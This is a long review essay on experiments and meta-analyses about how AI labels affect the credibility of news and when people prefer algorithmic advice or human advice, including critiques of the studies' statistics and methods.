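If readers care how much a person contributed, the wording of the label should matter. *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (Merle, Schneider and Krueger, 2026) tested this in October 2025 with a story of about 120 words on a new clothing trend. The 415 people in the analysis saw it as either a Reuters article or a post on a marketing company's blog, labeled AI-influenced, AI-assisted or AI-generated.

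On a seven-point scale, the story's message credibility was 5.03 when it was described as "influenced" by AI, 4.41 when described as "assisted" and 3.85 when described as "generated." The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, far larger than one would expect from an effect reported as small in both meta-analyses.

Two features of the experiment may have enlarged the gap. A footnote explained all three terms, so readers could compare their label with the other two. Merle and colleagues also excluded people who could not recall which label they had seen, whereas many readers of real news would miss or forget it. The study also had no group that read the story without an AI label, so it does not show how any of the labels compares with a journalist's byline.

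The label had no significant effect on source credibility, which depended more on the outlet, with Reuters scoring 5.21 and the blog 4.61. Readers apparently relied on the label when judging the story, but on reputation when judging Reuters. Kim and colleagues found that an AI label lowered source credibility too, but it may do less harm to a famous news agency than to the unfamiliar or invented outlets that experiments often use.

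The footnote described "generated" text as written by AI and edited by a human. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the penalty disappeared when readers learned that AI had written only a first draft, but here "generated" came last even though the footnote mentioned human editing. Readers may respond more to the word "generated" than to the footnote's explanation of it.

Merle and colleagues think the label "AI-influenced" is best for credibility, but they insist that newsrooms use it only when it accurately describes what AI did. Readers who later learned that AI had drafted a story labeled "AI-influenced" would have good reason to trust the outlet less.

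A longer explanation of how AI was used may not help either. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Some articles had no disclosure, some had one line about the use of AI, and others had a paragraph that described what AI did, said that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate the articles were.

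Only the paragraph-long disclosure lowered trust. Articles with a one-line disclosure scored about the same as those with none, even when the line said that an AI tool had "largely generated" the article. The paragraph's assurances about human review did not prevent the drop, perhaps because it also gave readers more to worry about, such as AI's role in "factual synthesis." The result is tentative because there were only 40 participants, and the experiment can't show which part of the paragraph lowered trust. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version, so readers may ask for information that makes them trust an article less.

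### Whether the penalty is a passing reaction to something new

ChatGPT was less than a year old when Altay and Gilardi began their first experiment. Readers may have rated AI's work lower because it was unfamiliar, in which case the gap should shrink as they get used to it.

The best support for this objection comes from the British experiment. Of the participants Wang and colleagues asked in mid-2024, 53% had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Before showing the article, the researchers gave a random half of the sample a short introduction to the technology, which mentioned that news organizations had started using it. They expected the introduction to make the AI label more damaging. Instead, the label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less among people who had read it. Since the average reduction was also 0.16 points, the label must have lowered perceived accuracy by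 roughly 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it.

If a few sentences can remove about two-thirds of the penalty, years of everyday use might remove most of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the introduction made AI seem normal, so the label was less of a shock. But the introduction may have worked by telling people that other newsrooms use AI, which is different from making them familiar with the technology. The researchers had also predicted the opposite result, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the finding.

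Measurements from different years don't show a clear decline in the effect of AI labels. In 2023, Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of human-written headlines by 2.1 percentage points. They compare this with an experiment Longoni and colleagues published in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, in which the drop was 1.9 or 3.6 points, depending on whether participants saw one kind of label or both. They also note that Toff and Simon found a drop of 3.6 points in the trustworthiness of whole articles.

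In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, the drop in perceived accuracy for ChatGPT's headlines was 0.21 points in 2023 and 0.12 in 2024. This is weak evidence that the effect is fading, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the second experiment added British participants, used fewer headlines and asked everyone about both sharing and accuracy.

Surveys suggest that people's reservations about AI in news have so far persisted as more people use AI. According to the Reuters Institute, the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who were comfortable with entirely human-made news rose by 4 percentage points. People who expected AI to make news less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 19 percentage points, and such views had grown stronger since 2024.

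Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Australia, Finland and Norway, which were not in the 2025 survey. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the same as in 2025. The countries surveyed changed, so the comparison is imperfect, but a rapid shift in opinion would probably have shown up.

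People can also be familiar with AI without being familiar with labels. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, writes that on average 24% of respondents in the nine countries had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week. For the rest, a label in an experiment may still have been new, even if they used a chatbot every day.

Still, inexperience with AI is a poor explanation for Merle and colleagues' results. About three-quarters of their participants used AI at least a few times a week, and only 6% never used it, yet they rated the "generated" story as much less credible than the "influenced" one. In a separate analysis, the label's effect on source credibility did not depend on how well people thought they could use and understand AI.

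Altay and Gilardi expect the penalty to depend on how people see AI being used. If people mostly use it to spread misleading content, or if news coverage mostly concerns such uses, readers may come to treat an AI label as a stronger warning. The label may matter less if readers regularly come across accurate and useful work by AI.

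## How the task and the news topic change the result

The conflicting results would make sense if people trust algorithms with some tasks but not others. For example, someone might follow a program's sales forecast but ignore its advice about whom to marry. An experiment would then find appreciation or aversion depending on the task the researchers chose.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, argue that how objective a task seems affects whether people trust algorithms to do it. They call a task objective if it involves quantifiable and measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends on opinion or intuition. People tend to believe that machines can be logical but lack emotion and intuition, so they expect algorithms to do badly at subjective tasks.

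Castelo and colleagues asked people how much they would trust an algorithm or a qualified human with each of 26 tasks. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) later asked language models about the same tasks in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, which lists them from most to least objective. Flying a plane, diagnosing a disease and giving directions are near the top, while recommending a romantic partner, a movie or music is at the bottom.

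People trusted the human more for 20 of the 26 tasks (77%). Only 13 of the 26 were classed as more subjective, so people trusted the human more for at least 7 of the 13 more objective tasks too. Castelo and colleagues report that people thought algorithms were better than human experts at some tasks, such as analyzing data and giving directions. So people are more likely to prefer an algorithm when the task is objective, but they may still prefer a human.

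Almost all of the 56,000 people in this research took part by seeing an advertisement. In one experiment, Facebook ads offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, the click rate was about four times as high for the human ad as for the algorithm ad (2.1% versus 0.5%). For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm, which Castelo and colleagues treat as equal.

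Clicks are real behavior, but they show interest in an offer, not whether someone would follow the advice. Facebook's software also partly determines who sees each ad, so the four ads may have reached different kinds of people.

Castelo and colleagues also tried to change how objective a task seemed. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a second pair of Facebook ads, both for an algorithm's dating advice. More people clicked the ad claiming that studies favor using objective data to choose a date.

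In another experiment, people used an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive prices. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap was much smaller (0.40 and 0.36) when participants had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

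This is good evidence that beliefs about a task affect how much people rely on an algorithm, because only the task's description changed. But the figures compare reliance on an algorithm under different descriptions, so they don't show that an objective description makes people prefer an algorithm to a human.

### Capability and personal treatment

Medical diagnosis is hard for this theory to explain. People in the study by Castelo and colleagues considered it one of the most objective tasks, yet patients often prefer a doctor's advice to a program's, as Promberger and Baron found for surgery. One possible reason is the high stakes, which Castelo and colleagues say make people less willing to rely on algorithms. Another, from Qin and colleagues (2025) in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, is that patients want to be treated as individuals.

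According to the Capability–Personalization Framework, people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer a human. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers behind the framework, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want to see themselves as unique and that they feel AI can't understand their personal situation, however much data it has learned from.

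To test the framework, Qin and colleagues pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated the 93 kinds of decision in these studies on how capable AI would seem and how necessary personal treatment would seem. People preferred AI by d = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) when AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. In all other cases, they preferred humans by d = 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63).

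An investor who wants a forecast of a company's share price probably thinks a computer can process market data better than a person can. The price will also be the same for every investor. For both reasons, the framework predicts that she will prefer the AI. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives stock forecasts as an example of AI appreciation. If she is deciding whether to put her pension into those shares, however, her age and her fear of losing money matter too, and she may want a human adviser.

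Now suppose she has a suspicious mole and knows that an AI identifies skin cancer from images more accurately than her doctor does. The framework predicts that she will still choose the doctor if she feels that a diagnosis requires someone who understands her circumstances. A theory based only on objectivity would predict that she would choose the AI, because people regard diagnosis as objective.

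If she wants a therapy session, the framework predicts that she will choose a human, because therapy is personal and she probably also thinks a human would be better at it. One might expect her to resist an AI therapist more than an AI diagnosis, since the AI now fails on both capability and personal treatment. The data don't show this. Qin and colleagues give separate results for four kinds of task in their supplement, including these after they removed eight outlying effect sizes:

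| Does AI seem more capable? | Does personal treatment seem necessary? | Example | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Forecasting a product's sales | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | Diagnosing skin cancer | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | Therapy | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | Running an experiment with human participants | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

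The examples illustrate the kinds of task, but the averages don't come from them. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* uses the sales, skin cancer and experiment examples for these combinations. Therapy is a plausible example of the remaining combination.

People resisted AI about equally in the three cases where the framework predicts aversion. The framework therefore seems better at predicting whether people will favor or resist AI than how strongly they will do so.

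The prediction intervals show where the true effect should fall in about 80% of similar new studies. They are much wider than the confidence intervals, which only describe uncertainty about the average. For tasks like sales forecasting, the interval implies that the true effect would favor humans in roughly one new study in five. So even if the framework is right about the average effect, it often won't predict the result of a particular experiment.

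The interval for tasks like diagnosing skin cancer lies entirely on the human side. This is the most distinctive support for the framework, because people preferred humans even where AI seemed more capable, but it comes from only 14 samples. When Qin and colleagues instead divided the tasks at the median ratings, this group grew to 23 samples. The average still favored humans, at −0.36, but the effect was less consistent, with the interval widening to −0.88 to 0.15.

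### Whether the framework could be wrong

Qin and colleagues designed the framework to reconcile published results. Their data include the original papers on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, so they partly tested the framework on the findings it was meant to explain.

The coders also had to judge what other people would think of a task. Some of the studies date from 2000, when an AI that could diagnose skin cancer would have seemed far less plausible than it does now. Even if coders agree on how capable AI seems, they may be wrong about what participants thought at the time.

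It is also hard to say which tasks need personal treatment. MIT Sloan describes movie recommendations as a personal task for which people are reluctant to rely on AI, but Castelo and colleagues cite Netflix's recommendations as an algorithm that people are used to and find convenient. MIT Sloan also notes that a recruiter may see résumé screening as impersonal while an applicant sees it as very personal. That is probably true, but it means someone could explain an unexpected result by deciding afterwards whose view counts.

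The framework could have been refuted, though, if people had preferred AI for personal tasks whenever it seemed more capable. Qin and colleagues also tried other ways of classifying the tasks, and these worked less well. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of the 93 decisions involved. Neither rating helped predict when people would prefer AI, whether combined with the other or with the original ratings.

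People slightly preferred humans (d = −0.20) for highly analytical tasks that needed little personal treatment. They leaned toward AI (d = 0.18) for emotional tasks at which AI seemed more capable, although the confidence interval included zero (−0.08 to 0.43). These results don't fit well with Castelo and colleagues' expectation that people favor algorithms for logical tasks and humans for emotional ones. But an analytical task isn't always objective. Interpreting an ambiguous contract may take a lot of logical reasoning, and two lawyers may still disagree about what it means.

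In the romantic-attraction experiment by Logg and colleagues, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice on how attractive someone would find a date than to advice from people. This seems to contradict both theories, because matchmaking is near the bottom of the list for objectivity and the answer presumably depends on the particular person.

A defender of the framework could reply that participants were predicting a stranger's feelings, much as a recruiter assesses an applicant, so their own uniqueness wasn't being ignored. The human advice also came from 48 strangers instead of a matchmaker, so participants may have thought the algorithm was more capable. The Facebook experiment gives the first point some support, because people who clicked on a dating ad were probably looking for advice for themselves, and they favored the human.

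Both replies are reasonable, but they came after the result was known. Researchers could test them by giving some people advice about their own dates and others advice about a stranger's, with the human adviser described as either a matchmaker or a crowd. They should ask a separate group beforehand how personal each task seems and how capable each adviser is, and publish their predictions before collecting the data. If people still gave the algorithm more weight on their own dates, even though they thought the task was personal and the matchmaker was more capable, the framework would be wrong about that case.

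### Robots, study methods and change over time

Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, and stronger when researchers measured attitudes instead of behavior. It was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and when each participant saw either the AI or the human but not both. Aversion was stronger in countries with high education and internet use.

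Lu suggests that people who worry about losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it. That could explain the result for unemployment, but countries differ in many other ways, and researchers may have studied different tasks in different countries. The result for education doesn't show that educated people are more averse, because the figures for education and internet use are national, not the participants' own.

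The researchers also tested other factors, including publication year, national income and the share of women in the sample, but do not list these among their main findings. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results. Published studies found more aversion than unpublished ones for personal tasks at which AI seemed less capable, but less aversion for personal tasks at which it seemed more capable.

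In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. On average, participants slightly preferred humans to AI (d = −0.21). They reacted most negatively to AI with a physical body, such as robots, and less negatively to AI assistants and algorithms.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, give some support to Zehnle and colleagues on this point. They analyzed 287 effect sizes and found an average of −0.15, with lower acceptance of AI that looked or spoke like a human. But seeming human isn't quite the same as having a body, since a robot vacuum cleaner has a body but no face, and a chatbot can sound human without a body.

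| | Qin and colleagues | Zehnle and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 442 | 440 | 287 |
| Average d | 0.27 or −0.50, depending on the task | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Robots or human-like AI | More appreciation for robots | Most aversion to robots | Less acceptance of human-like AI |
| Attitudes or behavior | More appreciation in attitudes | Attitudes improving most for judgments of competence | Less acceptance in behavior |
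| Change over time | Not among the main findings | Aversion approaching zero | Acceptance rising |

Castelo and colleagues found that people relied more on an algorithm after reading that it had human-like abilities, such as understanding emotions. This result concerns abilities, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a human-like appearance or manner puts people off. A company might therefore do better to tell people what its software can do than to make it look human.

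All three research teams agree that the task matters. Zehnle and colleagues found more resistance to AI in transportation and public safety than in business and management, where AI improves productivity. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was about 0.20 standard deviations lower for tasks that involved moral judgment and about 0.23 lower for tasks that involved sensitive personal data. It was about 0.48 higher when AI seemed more capable than humans. The capability result supports part of the framework, but moral judgment and privacy are not quite the same as a need for personal treatment. For example, a tax return contains sensitive data, but many people would be happy for the calculation to be impersonal.

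Study methods matter too, but the teams disagree about which ones. Unlike Qin and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no difference between experiments that showed participants both advisers and those that showed only one. They did find that acceptance was about 0.36 higher when researchers rewarded people for good performance. Rewards may therefore partly explain why people favored algorithms in the song and weight experiments, which rewarded accuracy. But these are comparisons across studies, and the studies with rewards may also have used different tasks.

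Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that were closer to real life. Some of the aversion may therefore come from artificial experiments in which people imagine an unfamiliar AI. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between real and hypothetical settings, but only 7 of their 287 effect sizes came from real settings, so they could easily have missed a difference.

Aversion also seems to be fading. Zehnle and colleagues found that it had fallen close to zero in the most recent years, particularly in people's judgments of how competent AI is. Li and colleagues estimated that acceptance rises by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that rate, the average gap of 0.15 they found would close in seven to eight years.

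The trend over time is a rough guide at best, because researchers study different tasks and AI systems from one year to the next. It could partly reflect researchers moving toward tasks for which people like AI. It is also poor evidence that people will soon want AI for everything, because an average near zero can hide a strong preference for AI in one task and for humans in another.

The trend also makes the framework's categories less fixed than they seem. The articles Qin and colleagues pooled appeared no later than 2022, so hardly any of their participants could have used ChatGPT. If people now think AI is more capable at a given task, the framework predicts they will switch to AI, but only if they think the task is impersonal. Comparing attitudes before and after 2022 would test this better than reanalyzing the old studies.

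### Sports, finance and politics

Bo and colleagues report a ranking in which writing a news article is a fairly subjective task, below hiring and firing employees and just above predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. But how subjective it is depends on the topic. A report on a company's earnings consists mostly of numbers, while a report on immigration requires a journalist to decide which facts matter and whose views to include. If trust in AI depends on the task, people should mind AI-written articles less in sports and finance than in politics.

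The framework of Qin and colleagues leads to a similar prediction for a different reason. Every reader of a newspaper gets the same article, so readers usually have little need for personal treatment. They should therefore prefer AI whenever they think it is better at the job than a journalist. They might think so for a list of share prices but not for an analysis of an election.

People's stated preferences for human or AI journalism vary widely by topic. Sun, Hu and Wu (2022) found that 73.7% of their respondents preferred human journalists for current affairs and politics, compared with 31.2% for sports, according to *The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025). Some of the other 68.8% may not have cared who wrote the sports report, so they didn't necessarily all prefer AI.

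These answers measure preference rather than credibility. A survey that names several topics also prompts people to compare them, which they have little reason to do when reading a single story.

Morosoli and colleagues tested whether the topic changes readers' reactions to an actual headline. They showed Dutch adults a headline and picture about either a private donation to the national museum or a rise in immigration caused partly by the war in Ukraine. The headline named either a human journalist or AI as the author. After exclusions, 207 people remained across the four combinations of topic and author.

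People rated the source as less credible, by about 0.37 standard deviations, when the author was labeled as AI. This drop did not differ significantly between the topics (p = 0.52), although the researchers had expected it to be larger for the political headline. The label also didn't make people feel the source was more able to persuade or mislead them, whichever headline they saw.

This is evidence against the idea that readers only mind AI in political news, since the average penalty also covers a simple announcement about a museum. But it is weak evidence that the topic makes no difference. With about 52 people per combination, the margin of error for the difference between the two penalties is more than half a standard deviation either way, which is larger than the average penalty. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a penalty twice as large for politics as for culture.

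When asked whether a human had written the headline, about 41% of participants answered correctly, 19% answered incorrectly and 40% said they didn't know. Authorship might have a larger effect, and one that depends more on the topic, when readers notice it.

The AI label made people less willing to share or talk about the immigration story, but not the museum story (p = 0.03 for the difference). Morosoli and colleagues suggest that people worry more about their reputation if they spread a false political story, though they didn't test this. Sharing was the only one of three outcomes on which the topic mattered, and the p-value is not far below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the result could be a fluke.

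The paper prints the sharing scale with 1 as "strongly agree," unlike its other scales. This is probably a misprint, because the average answer of 2.48 would otherwise mean that most people wanted to share the headlines. If the printed scale is correct, the result might be reversed.

Another problem is that each topic has only one headline. Immigration and a museum donation differ in how alarming, important and surprising they are, as well as in how political they are. Researchers would need many headlines on each topic to learn about politics and culture in general.

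Studies disagree about whether the news topic matters. Wang and Huang's meta-analysis found that an AI byline hurt evaluations of social and political stories more than those of other stories, but Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of how much a topic involved values, and Toff and Simon found no significant effect of topic either. In the German study, a software byline lowered the credibility of journalists' articles equally in soccer and finance, even though both topics are well suited to automation.

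There is therefore much stronger evidence that the topic affects which author people say they prefer than that it changes how much an AI label lowers credibility. The label's effect could still plausibly differ by a moderate amount between politics and sports, because most single experiments are too small to rule that out. But a newsroom shouldn't assume from surveys that it can label its sports reports as AI-written without losing credibility.

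## How professional expertise and knowledge of journalism change the result

Most participants in advice experiments are amateurs at the task, and few in news experiments have worked in a newsroom. A professional forecaster might have good reason to ignore an algorithm that an amateur should follow, and a reporter might notice what an automated story leaves out.

An expert who ignores an algorithm may ignore human advice too, so a fair test needs to compare algorithmic advice with human advice, and experts with amateurs.

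### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues ran such a test in Experiment 4. A US government employee who worked in national security sent the survey to email lists on the subject, and 70 professionals took part, most of them government employees or contractors. The researchers compared them with 301 lay people from Mechanical Turk.

Everyone did the weight-guessing task from Experiment 1A and estimated the probability of three events, which concerned Tesla's sales, sanctions for cyberattacks and Brexit. They then received advice. Some were told it came from an algorithm. The others were told that the weight estimate came from another person and that the forecasts were averages from a tournament in which thousands of people compete to predict world events. Tournament forecasters sound more competent than the strangers in the earlier experiments, so this was a harder test of whether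 people prefer algorithmic advice.

The lay participants still gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, moving less than the 30% of the way toward advice that is typical in this research. Averaged over both kinds of adviser, the gap in WOA between professionals and lay people was medium-sized (d = 0.60). The algorithm's advantage also differed between the two groups, but this interaction was much smaller (d = 0.23, p = 0.025).

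The professionals therefore differed from lay participants mainly in taking less advice of any kind. They didn't share the lay participants' preference for the algorithm, but that doesn't mean they preferred advice from people. Someone who ignores nearly all advice gives both sources a weight close to zero, so the two weights can't differ enough to show much of a preference.

Logg and colleagues mention an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice about a verdict. They suggest that their result may help explain why doctors and pilots resist algorithms, as Meehl's clinicians did. If so, a hospital that wants its doctors to use a diagnostic program may have to address their reluctance to take advice from anyone, including colleagues.

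The two groups differed in more than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay group, and the professionals were seven years older on average. They also had a chance to win an iPad instead of $10. When asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), the professionals averaged 3.7 and the lay participants 2.3, so many of the professionals evidently did not forecast every day.

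The experiment also doesn't show that the professionals took less advice because they knew more about the questions. The researchers expected them to feel expert about sanctions and Brexit, but not about Tesla or a stranger's weight, but the main tests average over all four tasks. If the professionals discounted advice just as heavily when guessing the stranger's weight, their habits or personalities would explain this better than their knowledge.

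### Whether ignoring the advice made experts less accurate

Logg and colleagues also conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they were reluctant to use the algorithm's advice. They measured accuracy on the three forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities someone gives that an event will happen and that it won't. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

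The advice on the three forecasts varied greatly in quality:

| Event | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | It delivered 76,230 | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions for a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016 | 12% | It happened on December 29 | 1.55 |
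| Britain formally starts the process of leaving the EU before July 1, 2017 | 54% | It happened on March 29 | 0.42 |

The professionals and the lay participants were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the lay participants were more accurate when it came from the algorithm. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.042) but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores.

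Following this advice probably did not make anyone more accurate. Adopting it on all three questions would have produced an average score of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 for answering 50% every time. For someone who began at 40% on every question and moved halfway to the advice, the average score would have worsened from 0.59 to 0.61. The advice would have helped people with worse first forecasts, but on the sanctions question it made forecasts less accurate for everyone who started above 12% and moved toward it.

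The professionals' results are also hard to explain this way. Overall, the type of adviser made almost no difference to accuracy, so if lay participants did better with the algorithm, the professionals must have done somewhat worse with it than with people. But both groups of professionals saw the same numbers and gave them little weight. With only about 35 professionals in each group, the difference could easily come from the forecasts they made before seeing any advice.

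Three events are also too few to measure forecasting skill. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice on them would have scored 0.03 instead of 1.55, and ignoring it would have looked like a mistake. If Tesla had delivered another 3,771 cars, the advice on Tesla would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08. The claim that experts lose accuracy by ignoring good advice is plausible, since averaging independent estimates usually helps, but this experiment adds little support for it. The finding about how much the professionals used the advice is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the three events turned out.

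### Scores for college applicants

Experts may also behave differently at work, where their decisions have consequences. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied admissions officers at a highly selective American university as they reviewed 19,545 real applications in the 2022 admissions cycle. Beside each application, the officers saw a score from 1 to 10 that ranked the applicant's predicted chance of admission, based on the university's past decisions.

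The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different years of data, and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. They did this because deliberately showing officers a worse score than an applicant deserved would have been unethical. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average. This let the researchers test whether an applicant did better when the officers happened to see the higher score.

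Which score officers saw made little difference. The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues say that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. A smaller effect is still possible and could matter to applicants, since when only 4% get in, even one extra percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

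A bigger gap between the scores did not have a bigger effect on officers' decisions, as it should have if they relied on the scores. The paper's breakdown by size of gap seems to have some signs reversed, judging by the admission rates printed next to them. With the signs corrected, the admission rate was about 2.4 percentage points higher when the score officers saw was three points higher, but about 4.3 percentage points lower when it was five points higher. Officers had no obvious reason to behave this way, so these results are probably due to chance.

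Lee and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but regarded differences of a point or two as meaningless. Admission rates rose steadily with the score, and the researchers take this as a sign that it mattered. But the models were built to predict the university's decisions from much of the same information officers read, so admission rates would have risen with the score even if nobody had looked at it.

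The experiment can't show whether the officers distrusted algorithms, because they never saw a human colleague's score for comparison. They also had good reasons not to follow small differences in the score. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read early, and the officers could read recommendation letters that the models had not used.

Experts in other fields sometimes respond to algorithms. Lee and colleagues describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of felony sentencing in Virginia, in which judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but were lenient to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. In another study they cite, staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a tool's recommendation when it displayed a wrong score. The staff seem to have used what they knew about a case to decide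 when to follow the tool.

### Journalists and software bylines

News experiments can include both journalists and ordinary readers, and so test whose ratings change more when the byline names software.

*Journalist versus news consumer* (Van der Kaa and Krahmer, 2014) describes a Dutch experiment with 64 journalists and 168 news consumers. The news consumers rated the articles about equally whether the byline named a journalist or a computer. The researchers created the soccer and stock market reports using the rules of an existing text-generating system and named the supposed author on every page.

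The journalists found the writer less trustworthy when the byline named a computer. On a five-point scale, they rated the computer 2.0 and the journalist 2.5 for trustworthiness (p = 0.008), a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The byline had no significant effect on how much expertise they thought the writer had.

Van der Kaa and Krahmer report that journalists and consumers did not differ in how they compared the trustworthiness of the two kinds of writer. The paper therefore doesn't show that journalists distrust software more than the public does. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly from each other.

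The paper does report that journalists rated the computer's expertise higher than consumers did, at 3.5 compared with 3.2. Several journalists left comments such as "This is actually not bad for a computer." However, the paper gives p = 0.048 for this difference, while the test result printed beside it (F = 1.90) corresponds to a p of about 0.17. One of the numbers must be wrong, so the finding is best ignored until someone checks the data.

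Jung and colleagues found the opposite effect of a byline in South Korea in 2017. They studied 400 members of the public and 164 professional journalists, and varied both the real and the declared author. Participants rated whether an article was well written, clear, professional and credible. Chuniversiteit's *Intrusion of software robots into journalism*, a blog's summary of the study, gives these average ratings out of 5:

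| Text and byline | Public | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text, credited to software | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Software's text, credited to a journalist | 3.21 | 2.85 |
| Journalist's text, credited to software | 3.41 | 3.33 |
| Journalist's text, credited to a journalist | 3.31 | 3.13 |

Journalists and the public both gave higher ratings when the byline named software. The difference was larger for journalists, whose jobs were at risk, than for the public (0.29 points versus 0.14). Journalists also distinguished more between the texts themselves. On average, they rated the human-written text 0.19 points higher than the software-written one, compared with 0.06 points for the public.

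The journalists' ratings fit the earlier suggestion, which Chuniversiteit also mentions, that people expect less from software. They gave their lowest rating, 2.85, to software-written text credited to a journalist, which would be disappointing work from a colleague. They rated the same text 3.23 when they thought a machine had written it. The journalists in Van der Kaa and Krahmer's study, who called the article they read "not bad for a computer," may have felt something similar.

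The results from the two countries may not conflict, because the researchers measured different things. The Korean ratings mostly concern the quality of the article, whereas the Dutch journalists gave the computer lower ratings for trustworthiness. An editor can think a match report by software is well written and still want someone to check the score. The studies also differed in country, articles and year, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

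Both experiments date from the era of template-written news, so they are poor evidence of how journalists would judge a language model's work today. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025), experts read a claim and rated four fact-checking articles about it, three by AI and one by an expert. They judged, among other things, how clearly each article presented its evidence and whether it was fit to publish. They could also answer that it would save time as a first draft. These ratings measure how useful the text is, but not whether a byline would change a journalist's opinion of it.

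Oh and Jung (2025), in *Harmonizing Traditional Journalistic Values With Emerging AI Technologies*, reviewed research on how journalists perceive AI. A journalist's view of AI in the newsroom is different from their rating of a particular article, since a reporter might welcome software that transcribes interviews and still dislike a story that software wrote. Repeating the Korean experiment with text from a current language model would be a better test.

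Journalists might also recognize AI text without a byline, but the nearest evidence concerns self-reported expertise in a subject, not experience in journalism. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news texts by humans and six language models. As a group, participants couldn't reliably tell which texts a machine had written, but those who reported more expertise in the subject made more accurate judgments (r = 0.35). Participants also judged whether the news was real or fake, so expertise may help more with spotting false claims than with recognizing machine-written text.

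### Readers who know how journalists work

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon tested whether readers who understand how journalists gather, check and produce news react differently to an AI label. Researchers call this understanding procedural news knowledge.

The participants were 1,483 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They first said how much they trusted the news media in general and answered four questions about how American newsrooms work. Each then read one of three stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation into Hunter Biden. HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up, had generated all three with its software. The byline named an invented news organization, "Intelligent Press."

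Half the participants saw a label above the story saying that the organization had used AI to generate it. Independently of this, half saw a list at the end linking to the news reports the software had drawn on.

The label lowered trust in the news organization from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 (p < 0.001). This drop is just under 0.2 standard deviations, about as small as the labeling penalty in other research. But the label didn't make people think worse of the story. They rated its accuracy at 2.06 without the label and 2.03 with it on a four-point scale, and their fairness ratings were almost unchanged too.

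Readers apparently took the label as information about the organization, so they thought less of it without rating the article as less accurate. In the British experiment on universal basic income, an AI label did lower an article's perceived accuracy. The two results may differ less than they seem to, because Toff and Simon's accuracy scale had only four points, which makes a small change harder to detect.

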